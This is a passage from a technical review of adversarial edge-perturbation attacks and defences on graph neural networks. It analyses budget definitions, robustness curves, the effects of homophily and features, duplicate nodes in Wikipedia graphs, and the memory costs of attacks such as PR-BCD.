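The drop on PubMed is suspiciously large, though. The attack flipped about 23 of the 40 targets (58%) in the smaller selection and 17 of the 50 (34%) in the larger one. The two selections differ only in that the larger one has 10 fewer random nodes and 20 extra nodes chosen by degree. Even if the attack had flipped all 10 of the missing random nodes, it could have flipped only about 4 of the 20 extra ones, although half of those have the lowest degrees in the graph and should be easy targets. Something besides the selection, such as the trained models or the splits, probably differed between the two experiments. The average drop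 of 9.8 points is easier to believe, since adding 10 nodes that the attack can't flip to 40 targets would reduce a misclassification rate of 50% to 40%.

Global attacks do not seem to follow the same pattern. On Cora ML and Citeseer, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that models under global attack misclassified nodes of all degrees at about the same rate, at every budget. They could not confirm that global attacks target low-degree nodes, as many researchers assume and the example with uneven degrees suggests. This may be because attackers do best to look for mixed neighbourhoods rather than small ones. In the toy model, a node whose neighbours are evenly split between the classes needs only two changes, whatever its degree.

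However, both graphs are sparse, and the top degree group in this analysis starts at 10 edges, well below the mean degree on Polblogs. The result therefore does not rule out a preference for low-degree nodes on denser graphs. It also does not contradict Zheng and colleagues' finding that TDGIA mainly hurts low-degree nodes, because TDGIA adds new nodes instead of rewiring existing ones.

### What 10% can mean

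Papers state budgets in at least four units: a number of changes per target, a share of the target's degree, a share of all edges, and a share of the edges that touch the attacked nodes. The last one comes from Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, where the attack is a genetic algorithm that repeatedly recombines and mutates sets of edge changes. Their budget is

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot |E[V_{att} : V]|$$

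where $V_{att}$ is the set of attacked nodes, $V$ the set of all nodes, and $E[V_{att}:V]$ the set of edges with at least one end in $V_{att}$. On their smaller graphs, the test set is 10% of the nodes. If those nodes are a random sample, an edge misses all of them with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so only about 19% of edges count towards the budget. A budget of 10% in this unit is therefore about 1.9% of all edges. On the full Cora graph, it comes to 100 changes instead of 528.

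*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2023), which introduced RUNG, sets the budget as a share of the target's degree when it compares defences under local attacks on Cora ML and Citeseer. A 10% budget is defined differently in this paper than in the work of Akhondzadeh and colleagues, and neither definition means 10% of all edges. The table calculates all three budgets for ogbn-arxiv, assuming that the attacker wants to flip a random tenth of the nodes, or 16,934 papers.

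| 10% of what | Total changes | Average per attacked node | Most changes at one node |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's degree | separate budget for each target | 1.4 | 10% of its degree |
| Edges touching attacked nodes | 21,998 | 1.3 | no limit |
| All edges | 115,779 | 6.8 | no limit |

The averages in the first two rows are almost equal, but the budgets allow very different attacks. If the budget is 10% of a paper's degree, the attacker cannot change any edges at a paper with fewer than 10 edges unless the experimenter rounds up. A shared budget lets the attacker skip hard targets and make ten changes at a paper with two edges.

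Accuracy also means different things in local and global attacks. In a local attack, each target is tested on its own altered copy of the graph, and the score is the share of targets still classified correctly. In a global attack, all the changes are made to one graph, where a change that helps to flip one node may help or hinder the attack on another. An accuracy of 60% at a "10%" budget in one kind of experiment therefore can't be compared with the same result in the other.

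The same percentage can also be reasonable on one graph and unreasonable on another. Akhondzadeh and colleagues consider the percentages usual for small graphs unrealistic on ogbn-arxiv, so they also test budgets of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%. In another experiment, they restrict changes to 1,000 random nodes that the attacker controls, like bought accounts on a social network. The attacker then tries to change the model's predictions for 1,500 other nodes. A number of controlled nodes is easier to picture than a percentage of edges, and it stays meaningful as the graph grows.

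### Limits on each node

A global budget can also come with a local limit, which stops the attacker from overwhelming single nodes. LR-BCD, a variant of PR-BCD, does not let any node's degree grow by more than a fixed fraction, such as 50%. As Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe it, the attack sorts the candidate edge changes by their gradient scores and works down the list, skipping any change that would break the limit for either of the edge's two nodes. It stops when it has used up the global budget.

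Such a limit binds very differently on sparse and dense graphs. Taken literally, a 50% limit lets the average blog in Polblogs gain 13 edges and a paper with two or three edges gain one. A paper with a single edge can gain none. In the toy model, an attacker who only adds edges can flip a node under this limit only if

$$\frac{d}{2} > 1 + d(2h-1), \quad\text{that is,}\quad h < 0.75 - \frac{1}{2d}$$

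A node with 27 edges is then safe if at least 73% of its neighbours share its class, and a node with four edges is safe if at least 63% do. The attacker can still delete edges or act through nodes further away.

On Cora ML, PR-BCD, which has no local limit, lowers a GCN's accuracy to 58.5% with a budget of 10% of the edges that touch attacked nodes. LR-BCD, which has a local limit, lowers it to 64.4% with the same budget. At 20%, the figures are 47.2% and 57.4%. The gap grows with the budget, presumably because a larger budget lets an attacker without a local limit add many more edges to individual nodes. Two papers that test the same model with the same nominal budget can therefore report accuracies 10 points apart if only one uses a local limit.

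### Curves instead of single budgets

Any single budget is somewhat arbitrary, and the ranking of attacks may depend on it. In evasion experiments on the three citation graphs, Ngo and colleagues found that PR-BCD was the best attack more often than any other when the budget was one change per target. With two to five changes, Nettack was best in 36 of 48 cases. Testing with only one of these attacks would make models look too robust at some budgets.

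Mujkanovic and colleagues avoid this with an envelope curve. They run several attacks at several budgets and keep the lowest accuracy at each budget. An attacker does not have to use the whole budget, so a result from a smaller budget also counts at every larger one, and the curve never rises as the budget grows.

To sum up the curve in one number, they use the accuracy of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network that ignores the edges, as a floor. Once a GNN falls below this level, its user would do better to throw the graph away. The relative area under the curve (RAUC) is the area between the envelope $c(b)$ and the accuracy of the MLP, up to the budget $b_0$ at which they meet:

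$$RAUC = \int_0^{b_0} \left(c(b) - a_{MLP}\right)\,db$$

They then rescale it so that 0% corresponds to the MLP and 100% to a model that is always right. For local attacks, they use the plain area under the curve up to a budget of 200% of the target's degree, where their attacks have flipped nearly every target.

Here is a small invented example with two attacks, in which the MLP has an accuracy of 60%:

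| Budget (share of edges) | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after attack A | 80 | 70 | 72 | 50 |
| Accuracy after attack B | 80 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| Envelope | 80 | 70 | 70 | 50 |

At a budget of 10%, neither attack beats what attack A achieved at 5%, so the envelope stays at 70. It then falls linearly from 70 to 50, crossing the MLP's level of 60 at a budget of 12.5%. The area above 60 is 75 for budgets up to 5%, 50 from 5% to 10%, and 12.5 from 10% to 12.5%, for a total of 137.5. A perfect model would have an area of $40 \times 15 = 600$, so the RAUC is 23%.

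RAUC works well for comparing defences on one graph, but across graphs it also depends on how informative the features are. Suppose the envelope stays the same, but better features raise the MLP's accuracy to 70%. The area shrinks to 25 units out of a possible 450, and the RAUC drops from 23% to 6%, although the GNN loses no more accuracy than before. On Polblogs, the MLP does no better than chance, so the floor is near 50% and the area can be large. A higher RAUC on Polblogs than on PubMed could simply mean that Polblogs has no useful features. Reports of RAUC for several graphs should therefore include the MLP's accuracy on each.

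### When the right answer changes too

An attack is supposed to fool the model without changing the correct answer. When the budget is large, it can be unclear whether the attack meets this condition. A person can check that a slightly altered image of a cat still looks like a cat, but nobody can check a graph this way. If an attacker replaces a paper's links to biology papers with links to physics papers, "biology" is no longer obviously the right answer given the graph.

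Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* using synthetic graphs, where they knew how the data was generated. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes are linked with a probability of 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't, which gives a typical node about as many same-class and different-class links as in Cora. The node features come from two overlapping bell curves, one per class, and are more informative the farther apart the curves are.

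Because the researchers knew these probabilities, they could calculate the most likely class of any node before and after an attack. They added new nodes to each graph and connected each one to additional nodes of the other class. The table gives the percentage of new nodes whose most likely class changed. The column headings show how accurately the best possible classifier can predict the class from features alone.

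| Changes per node | 51% | 68% | 93% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 9.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 35.9 | 25.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 76.5 | 66.6 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| Equal to its degree | 75.7 | 55.4 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Its degree plus two | 100 | 99.4 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

With weak features, four changes are enough to alter the right answer for two thirds of the nodes. A model that sticks to its original prediction in such a case is what Gosch and colleagues call over-robust: it stays unmoved by changes that ought to have changed its mind. They measure this as

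$$R^{over} = 1 - \frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

$R(f)$ is the average number of changes that model $f$ withstands, divided by the node's degree. $R(f,g)$ counts only the changes that do not alter the most likely class according to the ideal classifier $g$.

One experiment attacked a GCN on graphs with weak features (59% accuracy from features alone), using a budget equal to the node's degree. Under a deliberately weak attack, which connects a node to the members of the other class whose features are most similar to its own, 30.3% of the measured robustness was over-robustness, compared with 11.4% under Nettack. Correcting for over-robustness did not change the ranking of models under strong attacks, but it could change the ranking considerably under weak ones.

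Real graphs have no ideal classifier to compare against, so the evidence from them is indirect. On Cora ML, the same kind of weak attack needed more than ten changes to flip the prediction for the median node among those with one edge. Gosch and colleagues suspect that many of the most robust predictions are over-robust, but they cannot measure this. The strong local attacks of Mujkanovic and colleagues flipped nearly all their targets using at most twice as many changes as the target had edges, or two changes for a node with one edge. A GCN can thus be far too sensitive to some changes at a node and not nearly sensitive enough to others.

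One could object that the original label stays correct when the new edges are forged. A blog does not change its politics because a spammer links to it, and a paper's topic does not depend on who cites it, so a model that keeps predicting the original label is right. But a model that sees only the altered graph cannot know which edges are forged. When the attack has changed the most likely class, even the best possible classifier gets the original label wrong, so the error is weak evidence about the model's quality. On either view, accuracy under a very large budget does not reliably show whether a model is good.

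A budget set as a fixed number of changes causes this problem mainly on sparse graphs. Five changes exceed the degree of most papers in Cora, but in the toy model they don't overturn the majority among an average blog's neighbours. A budget set as a share of all edges can cause it on any graph, because the attacker may concentrate the changes on a few nodes. As Gosch and colleagues point out, 5% of Cora's edges gives the attacker 263 changes to distribute without restriction.

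Metattack seems to leave enough evidence in Polblogs to identify most blogs' politics, even though this graph looks like the worst case, with no features and attacks on up to 25% of the edges. SG-GSR still classified 87.8% of the blogs correctly at that budget, so most of the GCN's 46-point loss was avoidable. A stronger attack with the same budget might leave less evidence to recover.

### What to report about a budget

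A percentage budget is usable only if readers can convert it to a number of changes. For a global attack, a paper should give that number, the edge count used to calculate the percentage, whether each edge is counted once or twice, the number of attacked nodes, and any limit per node. A paper could report the Metattack experiment on Polblogs in one line: "4,178 changes, or 25% of 16,714 undirected edges; 3.4 changes per node; no limit per node."

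The essential details of a targeted attack are how the targets were chosen, their degrees, and the budget as both a count and a share of degree. Separate results for several degree groups are more useful than one average because readers can then compare nodes with 8 to 10 edges on Cora with nodes of the same degree on Polblogs. A count or a share alone doesn't allow this comparison, since a fixed count makes dense graphs look more robust and a small share rounds down to zero edges on sparse ones.

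It helps to report results for at least one small budget, such as a single change per target or 1% of the edges, because a small attack is less likely to change the correct answer along with the model's prediction. A full curve of accuracy against budget is better still, with horizontal lines for the accuracy of an MLP and of random guessing. The curve shows where each model stops benefiting from the graph, and readers can find the budget they need to compare results with another paper.

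## How does homophily change which attacks and defences work?

On a homophilous graph, the most damaging edges join nodes of different classes, and a defence can find many of them by looking for neighbours with dissimilar features. On a heterophilous graph, genuine edges also join dissimilar nodes, so this kind of defence may delete most of the graph. Some of the best-known attacks also stop working.

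### Why damaging edges join unlike nodes

Zhu and colleagues proved that on a homophilous graph a single edge change can hurt a simplified GNN only if it makes the graph less homophilous. Their GNN has two layers that average each node with its neighbours, and no nonlinear functions. The proof also assumes that:

- every node's features are a signal for its own class plus a constant that is the same for all nodes;
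- every node has the same share $h$ of neighbours in its own class, and its other neighbours come equally from the other classes;
- the target and its neighbours all have the same degree $d$;
- the training set includes every class, and the model fits it perfectly;
- the attacker changes one edge after training.

The attack loss is the highest score for a wrong class minus the score for the right class. It starts at −1, and the prediction flips when it rises above 0. Suppose there are $K$ classes and the attacker links the target to a node of another class that has $d_a$ edges. The loss then changes by

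$$\Delta\ell = \frac{(d+1)(K-1)\,S}{(d_a+1)^2\,\left(d(hK-1)+K-1\right)^2}$$

$$S = d_a\left((d+1)hK-d+K-2\right)+(d+2)(K-1)$$

Deleting an edge to a neighbour of the same class has the same effect, and the reverse changes have the opposite effect. $S$ is always positive when $h$ is at least $1/K$, the share of same-class edges expected if edges were random and classes were equal in size. The attacker can then do harm only by adding edges between classes or deleting edges within them. Changing edges to nodes with few neighbours does the most damage, because the denominator grows with the square of $d_a + 1$.

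The formula also shows how much homophily protects a node. With two classes and four edges at each node, one forged edge raises the loss by 0.24 if $h = 1$, by 0.38 if $h = 0.8$, and by 2.0 if $h = 0.5$. If these effects are additive, flipping the node takes five, three and one changes respectively, close to the counts in the simpler averaging model used earlier for budgets. When neighbours are weak evidence of a node's class, the trained model has to magnify small differences, which also magnifies the effect of the forged edge.

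Low homophily can therefore cancel the protection of a high degree. For average nodes, the formula gives an increase of 0.30 on Cora ($h = 0.81$, four edges) and 0.33 on Chameleon ($h = 0.28$, 28 edges).

Chameleon and Squirrel each have five classes, which puts the threshold at 0.2. Their homophily values, 0.28 and 0.24, are slightly above it, so the result for homophilous graphs still applies to them, although by this measure their wiring is almost random.

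Below the threshold, the effect of adding an edge depends on the new neighbour's degree. The neighbour passes on a mixture of its own features and those of its neighbours. If it has many edges in a strongly heterophilous graph, most of that mixture comes from classes other than its own. For example, with two classes, $h = 0$ and a target with four edges, linking the target to a node of the other class raises the loss by 0.28 if that node has one edge, but lowers it by 0.22 if it has four. An attacker who can link the target only to well-connected nodes should therefore choose nodes of the target's own class.

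Zhu and colleagues tested these predictions on five real graphs, allowing Nettack one change per target. They used the citation graphs Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, as well as FB100, a Facebook network of 2,032 people in two classes ($h = 0.53$), and a sample of 4,562 patents in five classes from Snap Patents ($h = 0.13$). Of the 587 changes that raised the attack loss, 586 added an edge. On the citation graphs, all of these changes reduced homophily.

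Half of the effective changes on FB100, and about a third on Snap Patents, joined nodes of the same true class. But all of these changes joined nodes that the surrogate GCN had assigned to different classes, so the predicted class seems to matter more than the true one. Almost all the partners on these two graphs had one or two edges, and none had more than five. The reversal for well-connected partners may rarely matter in practice, since an attacker can usually find a partner with few edges.

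### Keeping a node's own features separate

In a layer that takes a plain average, a node with four edges gives its own description a weight of one fifth, and a node with 27 edges gives it one twenty-eighth. Zhu and colleagues analyse a layer with a separate weight $\alpha$ for the node itself:

$$f(A, X) = \left((1-\alpha)\bar A+\alpha I\right)XW$$

Here $\bar A$ averages over the neighbours only, and $I$ is the identity matrix. They prove that when $h$ is above $1/K$, a damaging change raises the loss by less if $\alpha$ is larger than in the plain average. With two classes, $h = 0.8$ and four edges at each node, the loss rises by 0.29 for the plain average ($\alpha = 0.2$) and by 0.16 for $\alpha = 0.5$.

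At $\alpha = 1$ the increase is zero, because the model ignores the edges. Ignoring the edges often lowers accuracy on real graphs, but this loss does not appear in the proof, which assumes features that already identify every node's class.

Several models keep a node's own features separate from its neighbours'. GraphSAGE learns one set of weights for the node's features and another for the mean of its neighbours' features. APPNP predicts each node's class from its features, then repeatedly blends the prediction with those of its neighbours. GPR-GNN learns how much weight to give information from nodes at each distance, including the node itself.

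Zhu and colleagues attacked these models with Nettack before training, using three sets of 60 random targets and a budget equal to each target's degree. The table gives percentage accuracy on the targets before and after the attack. GraphSAGE-SVD is GraphSAGE with a low-rank approximation of the adjacency matrix, which keeps the graph's broad structure and drops much of the detail.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | FB100 | Snap Patents |
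|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.8 → 18.3 | 72.8 → 20.6 | 56.1 → 0.0 | 30.6 → 2.2 |
| GPR-GNN | 82.2 → 21.7 | 67.8 → 24.4 | 56.7 → 2.8 | 27.8 → 4.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 82.2 → 36.7 | 70.6 → 31.7 | 60.0 → 33.9 | 24.4 → 16.7 |
| APPNP | 72.2 → 58.3 | 68.3 → 56.1 | 58.9 → 36.7 | 28.3 → 25.0 |
| GNNGuard | 77.2 → 58.3 | 67.8 → 59.4 | 67.2 → 0.6 | 28.3 → 9.4 |
| GraphSAGE-SVD | 77.2 → 71.7 | 70.0 → 67.8 | 60.0 → 60.0 | 27.2 → 26.7 |
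| MLP (no edges) | 64.4 | 70.6 | 57.8 | 30.0 |

Under attack, GraphSAGE keeps twice as much accuracy as the GCN on Cora. Ngo and colleagues also found it the most robust of four undefended models on the citation graphs. Poisoning with Nettack made it misclassify 48% of targets on average, compared with 53% to 57% for the others. But keeping a node's own features separate from its neighbours' doesn't guarantee robustness, as GPR-GNN barely improves on the GCN. GPR-GNN may learn to put too little weight on the node's own features, because training on clean data doesn't optimise for robustness.

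Under attack, the MLP beats every GNN in the study on Citeseer and Snap Patents, and it ties with the best GNN on PubMed at 86.1%. Cora is the only dataset where a GNN beats it by more than three points. On FB100 and Snap Patents, the GCN is about as accurate as the MLP even before the attack, so the edges were of little use to the GCN.

This also explains why Metattack, a global attack, barely affects the GCN on FB100. With a budget of 20% of the edges, it lowers the GCN's accuracy from 83.1% to 32.0% on Cora, but only from 54.2% to 52.6% on FB100, where the budget allows over 15,000 changes. Yet Metattack wiped out the GCN's accuracy on Polblogs, which, like FB100, is a small, dense social graph with two classes. The GCN had learned a lot from the edges of Polblogs and almost nothing from those of FB100, so changing FB100's edges could do little to lower its accuracy.

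Models that rely less on edges also get stronger certificates. Zhu and colleagues computed certificates by classifying many randomly altered copies of each graph and taking the majority vote. On Cora, correct predictions were certified against an average of 8.5 deleted edges for APPNP and 1.8 for the GCN. The MLP's certificate would be unlimited because it ignores edges.

### Attacks on Chameleon and Squirrel

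Ngo and colleagues compared the three citation graphs with two Wikipedia graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel. They averaged the misclassification rates of undefended models over seven attacks, including GOttack, which searches like Nettack but considers fewer candidate edges. With one change per target, the average was 27.78% on the citation graphs and 33.96% on the Wikipedia graphs. With five changes, it was 52.21% on the citation graphs and 46.86% on the Wikipedia graphs. They conclude that the first change does more harm on heterophilous graphs, while additional changes do more harm on homophilous graphs.

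The two averages cover different models, because two of the four undefended models exceeded the resource limits on Squirrel and one did on Chameleon. The next table therefore covers only the GCN, under poisoning. It gives the percentage of targets misclassified, both as an average over the seven attacks and for the most successful attack on each graph.

| Graph | One change, average | One change, best attack | Five changes, average | Five changes, best attack |
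|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 29.4 | 33.5 | 58.9 | 65.1 |
| Citeseer | 29.9 | 36.4 | 59.1 | 63.7 |
| PubMed | 30.3 | 35.6 | 50.4 | 59.2 |
| Chameleon | 43.8 | 66.4 | 51.3 | 74.9 |
| Squirrel | 41.6 | 70.3 | 52.3 | 74.3 |

Under the best attack, the GCN is more vulnerable on the Wikipedia graphs than on the citation graphs at both budgets. GraphSAGE is also more vulnerable on the Wikipedia graphs after one change, but after five it is about equally vulnerable on both groups (58% on the Wikipedia graphs and 60% on the citation graphs). The reversal in the averages is therefore due in large part to attacks that fail on Chameleon and Squirrel, and those failures should not be taken as evidence that the graphs are safer.

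Nettack fails most clearly on the Wikipedia graphs, where its mean rank among the seven attacks is 5.48, compared with 1.64 on the citation graphs. With five changes made after training, it flips the GCN's predictions for 2% of targets on Squirrel and 6% on Chameleon.

Nettack and GOttack both do badly on the Wikipedia graphs, possibly because of the search method they share. Low homophily alone can't explain Nettack's poor results, because Nettack was very effective against the GCN on Snap Patents, which is even more heterophilous and has about five edges per node. The choice of surrogate doesn't explain them either, since FGA, PGD and PR-BCD also use a GCN surrogate and work well on both Wikipedia graphs.

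### A nearly random attack

L1D-RND, the naive baseline of Ngo and colleagues, improves from a mean rank of 6.27 on the citation graphs to 2.33 on the Wikipedia graphs. It needs no surrogate, gradients or class labels. For each change, it picks at random between adding and removing an edge:

- To add an edge, it draws a random sample of nodes that are not neighbours of the target and links the target to the one with the most edges.
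- To remove an edge, it draws a random sample of the target's original neighbours and cuts the link to the one with the highest influence score. The score adds up the absolute feature values of that neighbour and the nodes around it (the L1 norm that gives the attack its name).

L1D-RND chooses well-connected partners, which do the least damage according to the formula from Zhu and colleagues. This fits its poor results on the citation graphs but does not explain its success on Chameleon and Squirrel, where the formula also predicts that low-degree partners would work better. Running L1D-RND with low-degree partners would be an easy way to test whether this mismatch comes from the formula or from the GCN's training.

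With one change after training, L1D-RND flips 25% of the GCN's targets on Squirrel, but the standard deviation is 33 points, so a single run is weak evidence. With five changes, it flips 71%, about as many as FGA (72%) and PR-BCD (73%). Someone who tested this GCN only with Nettack would report a misclassification rate of 2% and miss that a nearly random attack flips most of the targets.

### When a low misclassification rate means little

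Defended models misclassify fewer targets on the Wikipedia graphs than on the citation graphs. As the budget rises from one change to five, Ngo and colleagues report average rates from 16.08% to 23.33% on the Wikipedia graphs and from 20.11% to 40.82% on the citation graphs. They suggest that heterophilous graphs are more resistant to attack. Rates for individual defences, with one change after training, make that doubtful:

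| Defence | Cora | Citeseer | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | 7.4 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| RUNG | 18.6 | 18.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| GRAND | 16.3 | 20.5 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| GARNET | 18.9 | 20.0 | 13.7 | 13.0 |

GNNGuard's rate on Chameleon is zero for every attack and budget because, as Ngo and colleagues explain, the defence deletes every edge in the graph. The attacker's changes cannot affect a model that uses no edges, so the zero doesn't measure how well GNNGuard tells forged edges from genuine ones. The zero also lowers the average for heterophilous graphs.

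GNNGuard does badly on other graphs with low homophily. It misclassified 31.4% of targets on Squirrel, and Nettack reduced its accuracy on FB100 from 67.2% to 0.6%. The same defence can therefore appear fully robust on one heterophilous graph and fail on another, depending on how many edges its filter removes.

RUNG is harder to judge because Ngo and colleagues interpret its low attack success rates in opposite ways. Their main text calls it the best defence on heterophilous graphs, because attacks flip its predictions for only about 2% of targets. Their appendix treats the drop in this rate, from 18.63% on the citation graphs to 1.47% on the Wikipedia graphs, as a decline in performance and concludes that RUNG struggles without homophily. The caption of the table that reports these rates says "Higher is better", which is true for an attack but not for a defence.

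The appendix makes the same mistake with GRAND and GARNET. It describes GRAND's lower rate as a deterioration, and it describes the rise in GARNET's rate under poisoning, from 19.47% on the citation graphs to 24.02% on the Wikipedia graphs, as a gain. Its claim that defences built on homophily fail on heterophilous graphs may still be right, but these numbers don't support it.

The main text is right about the direction, but RUNG's low rate may have the same cause as GNNGuard's zero. On a heterophilous graph, RUNG could exclude most neighbours as too dissimilar. It still seems to use some edges, since its rate rises to 12–14% when the attacker changes the graph before training. Knowing its clean accuracy and the share of neighbours it uses would help determine whether the cause is the same.

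Because a misclassification rate covers only initially correct targets, it leaves out clean accuracy. If these targets represent the test set and the attack corrects no errors, then

$$a_{attacked} = a_{clean}\,(1-m)$$

where $a$ is accuracy and $m$ the misclassification rate. A model that gives every node the same label has a rate of zero on any graph. With five equally large classes, its accuracy is 20%.

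The MLP's accuracy is a useful baseline here too. Zhu and colleagues also tested CPGNN, which learns how often each pair of classes is linked. Metattack lowers CPGNN's accuracy on Cora from 80.7% to 74.6%, while the MLP stays at 64.6%. The MLP is more robust if we measure only the accuracy lost, but CPGNN is the better choice because it is more accurate even under attack.

### Defences that compare features

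Defences that filter edges by feature similarity depend on the features as much as on homophily. On Polblogs, the placeholder features give any two blogs a similarity of zero, so a filter with a threshold above zero deletes all 16,714 edges. The model's misclassification rate would then be zero, as on Chameleon, but its accuracy would be near 50%. A filter with a threshold of zero deletes nothing, so it offers no protection.

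Other defences can have the same problem less visibly. RGDM, the defence from Wang and colleagues, groups nodes by their features before it reconstructs edges, so placeholder features would make the groups arbitrary. A defence could instead compare blogs by their links, for example by counting shared neighbours, but the attacker can change those links.

Rich text has the opposite effect. In *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested models on ten graphs whose nodes carry text, including citation graphs, shopping graphs and two social networks. The GNNs used features that the language model RoBERTa produced from each text. GNNGuard was among the best models when an attack changed 20% of the edges after training. Lei and colleagues argue that earlier studies underrated GNNGuard because they used simple word counts as features.

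The same reliance on text became a weakness when an attack changed the text instead of the edges. The attack replaced the texts of 40% of the test nodes with text from a language model. GNNGuard and RUNG lost much of their accuracy, while the plain GCN held up well. A false text misleads the classifier, and it can also cause a similarity filter to discard genuine neighbours that could have corrected the error.

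This trade-off also varies by graph. On PubMed, where the texts reveal a lot about the class, models depend less on edges than they do on two graphs of shopping products, and attacks on edges do less harm.

GNNGuard's good result against edge changes, however, comes from a transfer attack. The attacker computed the changes on a GCN with word counts as features, so it could not look for nodes to link whose RoBERTa features would pass the filter. An adaptive attacker can, so this result does not show how well GNNGuard withstands adaptive attacks.

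### Duplicate pages in Chameleon and Squirrel

Ngo and colleagues list 2,277 nodes for Chameleon and 5,201 for Squirrel, the sizes of the original graphs. Their experiments therefore include the duplicate pages that *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* found in both.

Duplicate pages can distort an attack experiment. If a test page has a duplicate in the training set, a model can classify it by recognising its neighbours, without learning anything general about the classes. Attacks target only nodes that the model classified correctly, so such pages are likely to be overrepresented among the targets. Changing a single edge might then be enough to break the match, which could contribute to the large effect of the first change on these graphs.

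How often a page has a twin in the training set depends on the split. Ngo and colleagues train on 10% of the nodes, so a page with one twin has about a 10% chance that the twin is in the training set, and a page with ten twins has a 65% chance that at least one is. Larger training sets would make the problem worse.

It's unclear how much of the difference between the Wikipedia and citation graphs would remain without the duplicates. Removing them drastically changed the ranking of models on unattacked data, so the ranking of defences could change too. Repeating the attacks on deduplicated versions would test this. Until then, FB100 and Snap Patents are a useful check, and Nettack does great damage on both.

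### What to report about homophily and features

Papers should report both adjusted and unadjusted homophily, whether the features are text, word counts or placeholders, and whether the graph contains duplicates.

Papers should report every misclassification rate with the model's clean accuracy and the accuracy of an MLP on the same nodes. For a defence that filters edges, the share of edges it keeps on the clean graph is just as important. A misclassification rate of 0.00% means something very different if the defence keeps 90% of edges than if it keeps none.

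Comparisons between graphs should use the same models on each graph and report the strongest attack separately from the average. As precautions, Lei and colleagues also leave out models with much lower clean accuracy than the rest, and rank the others both by accuracy under attack and by the drop from clean accuracy. A model that ranks well only on the drop may have had low clean accuracy to begin with.

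## Why do attacks and defences run out of memory or time on large graphs?

Most attacks store a number for every pair of nodes, so a graph with ten times as many nodes needs a hundred times as much memory. Some newer attacks avoid this by considering only a small share of the pairs at a time. Some attacks and defences fit in memory but take too long to run.

### A number for every pair of nodes

A dense adjacency matrix stores all $n^2$ entries, including the zeros. At 4 bytes per entry, it takes $4n^2$ bytes. A sparse matrix stores only the existing edges, using about 20 bytes per entry for two 8-byte node numbers and a 4-byte weight. The table counts each edge in both directions. It includes ogbn-products, a graph of products that Amazon customers buy together.

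| Graph | Nodes | Dense matrix | Sparse matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polblogs | 1,222 | 6 MB | 0.7 MB |
| Cora | 2,708 | 29 MB | 0.2 MB |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 1.6 GB | 1.8 MB |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 115 GB | 46 MB |
| ogbn-products | 2,449,029 | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |

Training a GCN requires only the sparse matrix, because a node's sum runs over its existing neighbours. An attacker also has to know what would happen if an absent edge were added. Suppose a layer computes $Z = \hat A M$, where $\hat A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix and $M$ holds the nodes' transformed descriptions. If we treat the normalisation as fixed, the loss responds to the entry for nodes $i$ and $j$ as

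$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat A_{ij}} = g_i \cdot m_j$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to row $i$ of $Z$, and $m_j$ is row $j$ of $M$. This product is usually non-zero whether or not the two nodes are linked, so even a sparse matrix has a dense gradient.

Besides the gradient, PGD needs several other matrices of this size: the probability of flipping each edge, the altered adjacency matrix, its normalised version, and intermediate results for computing the gradient. An optimiser such as Adam, which keeps two running averages per variable, would add two more. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) puts the memory for a dense attack on PubMed at about 20 GB, roughly 13 times the size of the matrix itself, and estimates about 1 TB for PGD on ogbn-arxiv.

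Ngo and colleagues used graphics cards with 44 GB of memory. Such a card can hold one dense matrix for a graph of up to about 105,000 nodes, or 13 such matrices for a graph of up to about 29,000 nodes. PubMed is below both limits, but ogbn-arxiv is above both, which is why FGA and PGD ran out of memory on it.

FGA fails because its code keeps the whole gradient matrix. This is avoidable, at least when the attacker may change only the target's own edges, because the attack then needs only one row of the matrix. For ogbn-arxiv, that row has 169,343 numbers and takes up 0.7 MB. The failure is therefore little evidence against the attack's basic idea.

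Metattack is more demanding because it computes a new gradient through an entire training run for every edge it changes. With a budget of 25% of the edges, it does this 4,178 times on Polblogs and 11,081 times on PubMed, where the matrix is also much larger.

### PR-BCD: a random block of candidate edges

PR-BCD, which Geisler and colleagues introduced, keeps PGD's basic procedure but applies it to only $b$ pairs of nodes at a time. Each pair in this block has a value $p$ between 0 and 1, the probability of flipping it. The attack works as follows:

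1. Draw $b$ pairs at random and set their values to (almost) zero.
2. Run the model on a graph in which each absent edge in the block has weight $p$ and each existing edge in the block has weight $1-p$.
3. Compute the gradient of the attack loss for these $b$ values only, and move each value in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project the values back to the budget, so that each is between 0 and 1 and their sum is at most $\Delta$.
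5. Replace the pairs whose value is zero with new random pairs. If more than half the block is non-zero, replace the half with the lowest values.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several hundred times, then stop replacing pairs and fine-tune the remaining values.
7. Turn the probabilities into actual edge changes. The attack tries the $\Delta$ pairs with the highest values and several random draws, and keeps the most damaging set that respects the budget.

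The projection first clips every value to the range from 0 to 1. If the sum still exceeds the budget, it subtracts the same amount $\lambda$ from every original value before clipping, choosing $\lambda$ so that the sum equals the budget. Suppose the budget is two changes and a gradient step has produced the values 1.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0 and −0.2. Clipping them gives a sum of 2.5. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the values become 1.0, 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0 and 0, which add up to 2. The attack keeps the first three pairs and replaces the others.

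The attack's extra memory grows in proportion to $b$ instead of $n^2$. The block has to be larger than the budget, but it can be far smaller than the number of pairs. Geisler and colleagues measured the memory and time of global attacks on a GCN:

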